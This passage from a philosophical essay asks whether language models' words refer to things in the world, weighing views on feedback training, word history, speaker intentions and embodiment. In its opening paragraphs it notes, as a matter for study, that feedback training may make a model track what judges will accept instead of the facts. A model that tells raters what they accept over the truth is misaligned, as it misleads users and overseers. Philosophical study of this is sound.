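A model trained on feedback will probably have states that track the facts in subjects where judges can spot mistakes, and states that track what judges will accept in other subjects. The shopping study suggests that a model may also keep a state that carries the right information while training weakens that state's influence on what the model writes.

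A judge's opinion is also part of the world, so a state that tracks it could satisfy both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. But the state would be about the wrong thing. For example, a state that seemed to represent a property of uranium might instead represent what raters believe about uranium. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have partly "alien" contents, which track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. A state that represents whatever a rater will accept about uranium would be a mild case of this.

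In their paper, they treat theories of content as tools for scientific explanation, so they regard traditional worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided. Here, though, whether a state represents the facts or the judges' opinions makes a difference to what we should predict. Researchers could find an internal state that influences a model's answers and test it on questions that judges usually get wrong. The case for reference to the world would be stronger if the state followed the facts on those questions, whereas if it followed the judges, feedback would have connected the model to people's opinions. By the same reasoning, automatic checks could be more reliable than judges at selecting for tracking the truth, though only for whatever the program checks.

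### Words with a history

Feedback matters much less if words can refer because of where they came from. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

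Luke's word refers to Peano because it belongs to a chain of use that leads back to him. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they call an elm a beech, they still say something false about the tree. On this view, which philosophers call externalism, a speaker can refer to a thing while knowing very little about it.

A model trained on Luke's sentence receives words with the same history. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words, and they leave it open. Membership might require intending to use words as other people do, though perhaps only implicitly, as a young child does.

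Feedback could strengthen the case that models belong to a speech community, in a way they don't discuss. Their initial evidence for membership is that models such as ChatGPT converse in ordinary ways, and post-training is largely responsible for that. A base model that responds to a request for a story by writing three more requests looks less like a member of any speech community.

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing itself and add to what the community knows about it, while consumers only use that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to him when we use it. On Grindrod's view, a language model is only ever a consumer, but it can refer in the same way. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the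 practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition. Something else then has to determine which of two people called Aristotle a model is talking about, and Grindrod suggests that the rest of the conversation might do so.

Other philosophers deny that history is enough. Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think that the historical account suits names and words such as "water" much better than it suits "democracy" or "here". A language model has no location for "here" to pick out. They extend this criticism to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who use "democracy" as an example of a word that people learn through social practice.

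Baggio and Murphy hold that people, not words, refer to things. They still want a model's false sentence about Peano to count as false, however each reader interprets it. So they say the sentence is about Peano, in the sense that he is its subject matter, even though the model hasn't referred to him.

### Intentions and tests

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even literal meaning requires a speaker with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. On their view, feedback would matter only if it could produce those intentions, and making some answers more likely than others doesn't obviously do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the more generous view that a model's words can get their reference from its designers' intentions. Feedback could then be one way the designers carry out those intentions.

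Bender and Koller also tie meaning to intention, but their argument leaves more room for feedback. In slides for a talk, Bender explains that the octopus failed because a learner needs access to the outside world, so that communicative intents can be "hypothesized and tested". A rating provides a limited test of this kind. The model's answer depends on what the user seems to want, and the rating shows whether a judge approved. But a low rating could mean that the model misread the request or that it understood the request and answered badly. The rating alone also doesn't show the model the thing the user was talking about.

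In another set of slides, Bender (2024) describes a language model as a model of how word forms are distributed in text. That description fits a base model, but whether her argument applies to a model after preference training depends on whether a judge's reaction counts as access to the outside world.

The views therefore give feedback very different roles:

| View | What a model needs for its words to refer | Role of feedback |
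|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, from preference training | Internal states that training selected for carrying information about things | Decisive, if it rewards accuracy |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, from pretraining | The same, but prediction does the selecting | Helpful, because prediction may do this only in limited domains |
| Bender | A way to test guesses about what speakers intend | Possibly helpful |
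| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words with the right history, and membership of a speech community | Not required, but may help with membership |
| Grindrod | Use of words within an existing practice | Irrelevant |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The right kind of intentions | Irrelevant unless it produces them |
| Baggio and Murphy | A mind that connects language with the world | Irrelevant |
| Harnad | The ability to recognise and handle enough things directly | Irrelevant without a body |
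| Cojocariu | A history of direct encounters with things | Irrelevant, because the encounters are the raters' |

Some of these opponents might agree about a robot that learns from its own actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot's body adds nothing to its reference if the model never learns from what the robot does. Their example is SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures don't change the model. Newer models train on images, language and the robot's movements together. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière count these among the most interesting cases, because training keeps some internal states for helping the robot's actions succeed. Harnad also thinks a language model could have a chance of meaning what it says if it were an autonomous robot that learned to recognise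 and handle things for itself. He emphasises the robot's contact with things, while Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise training that depends on whether the robot succeeds.
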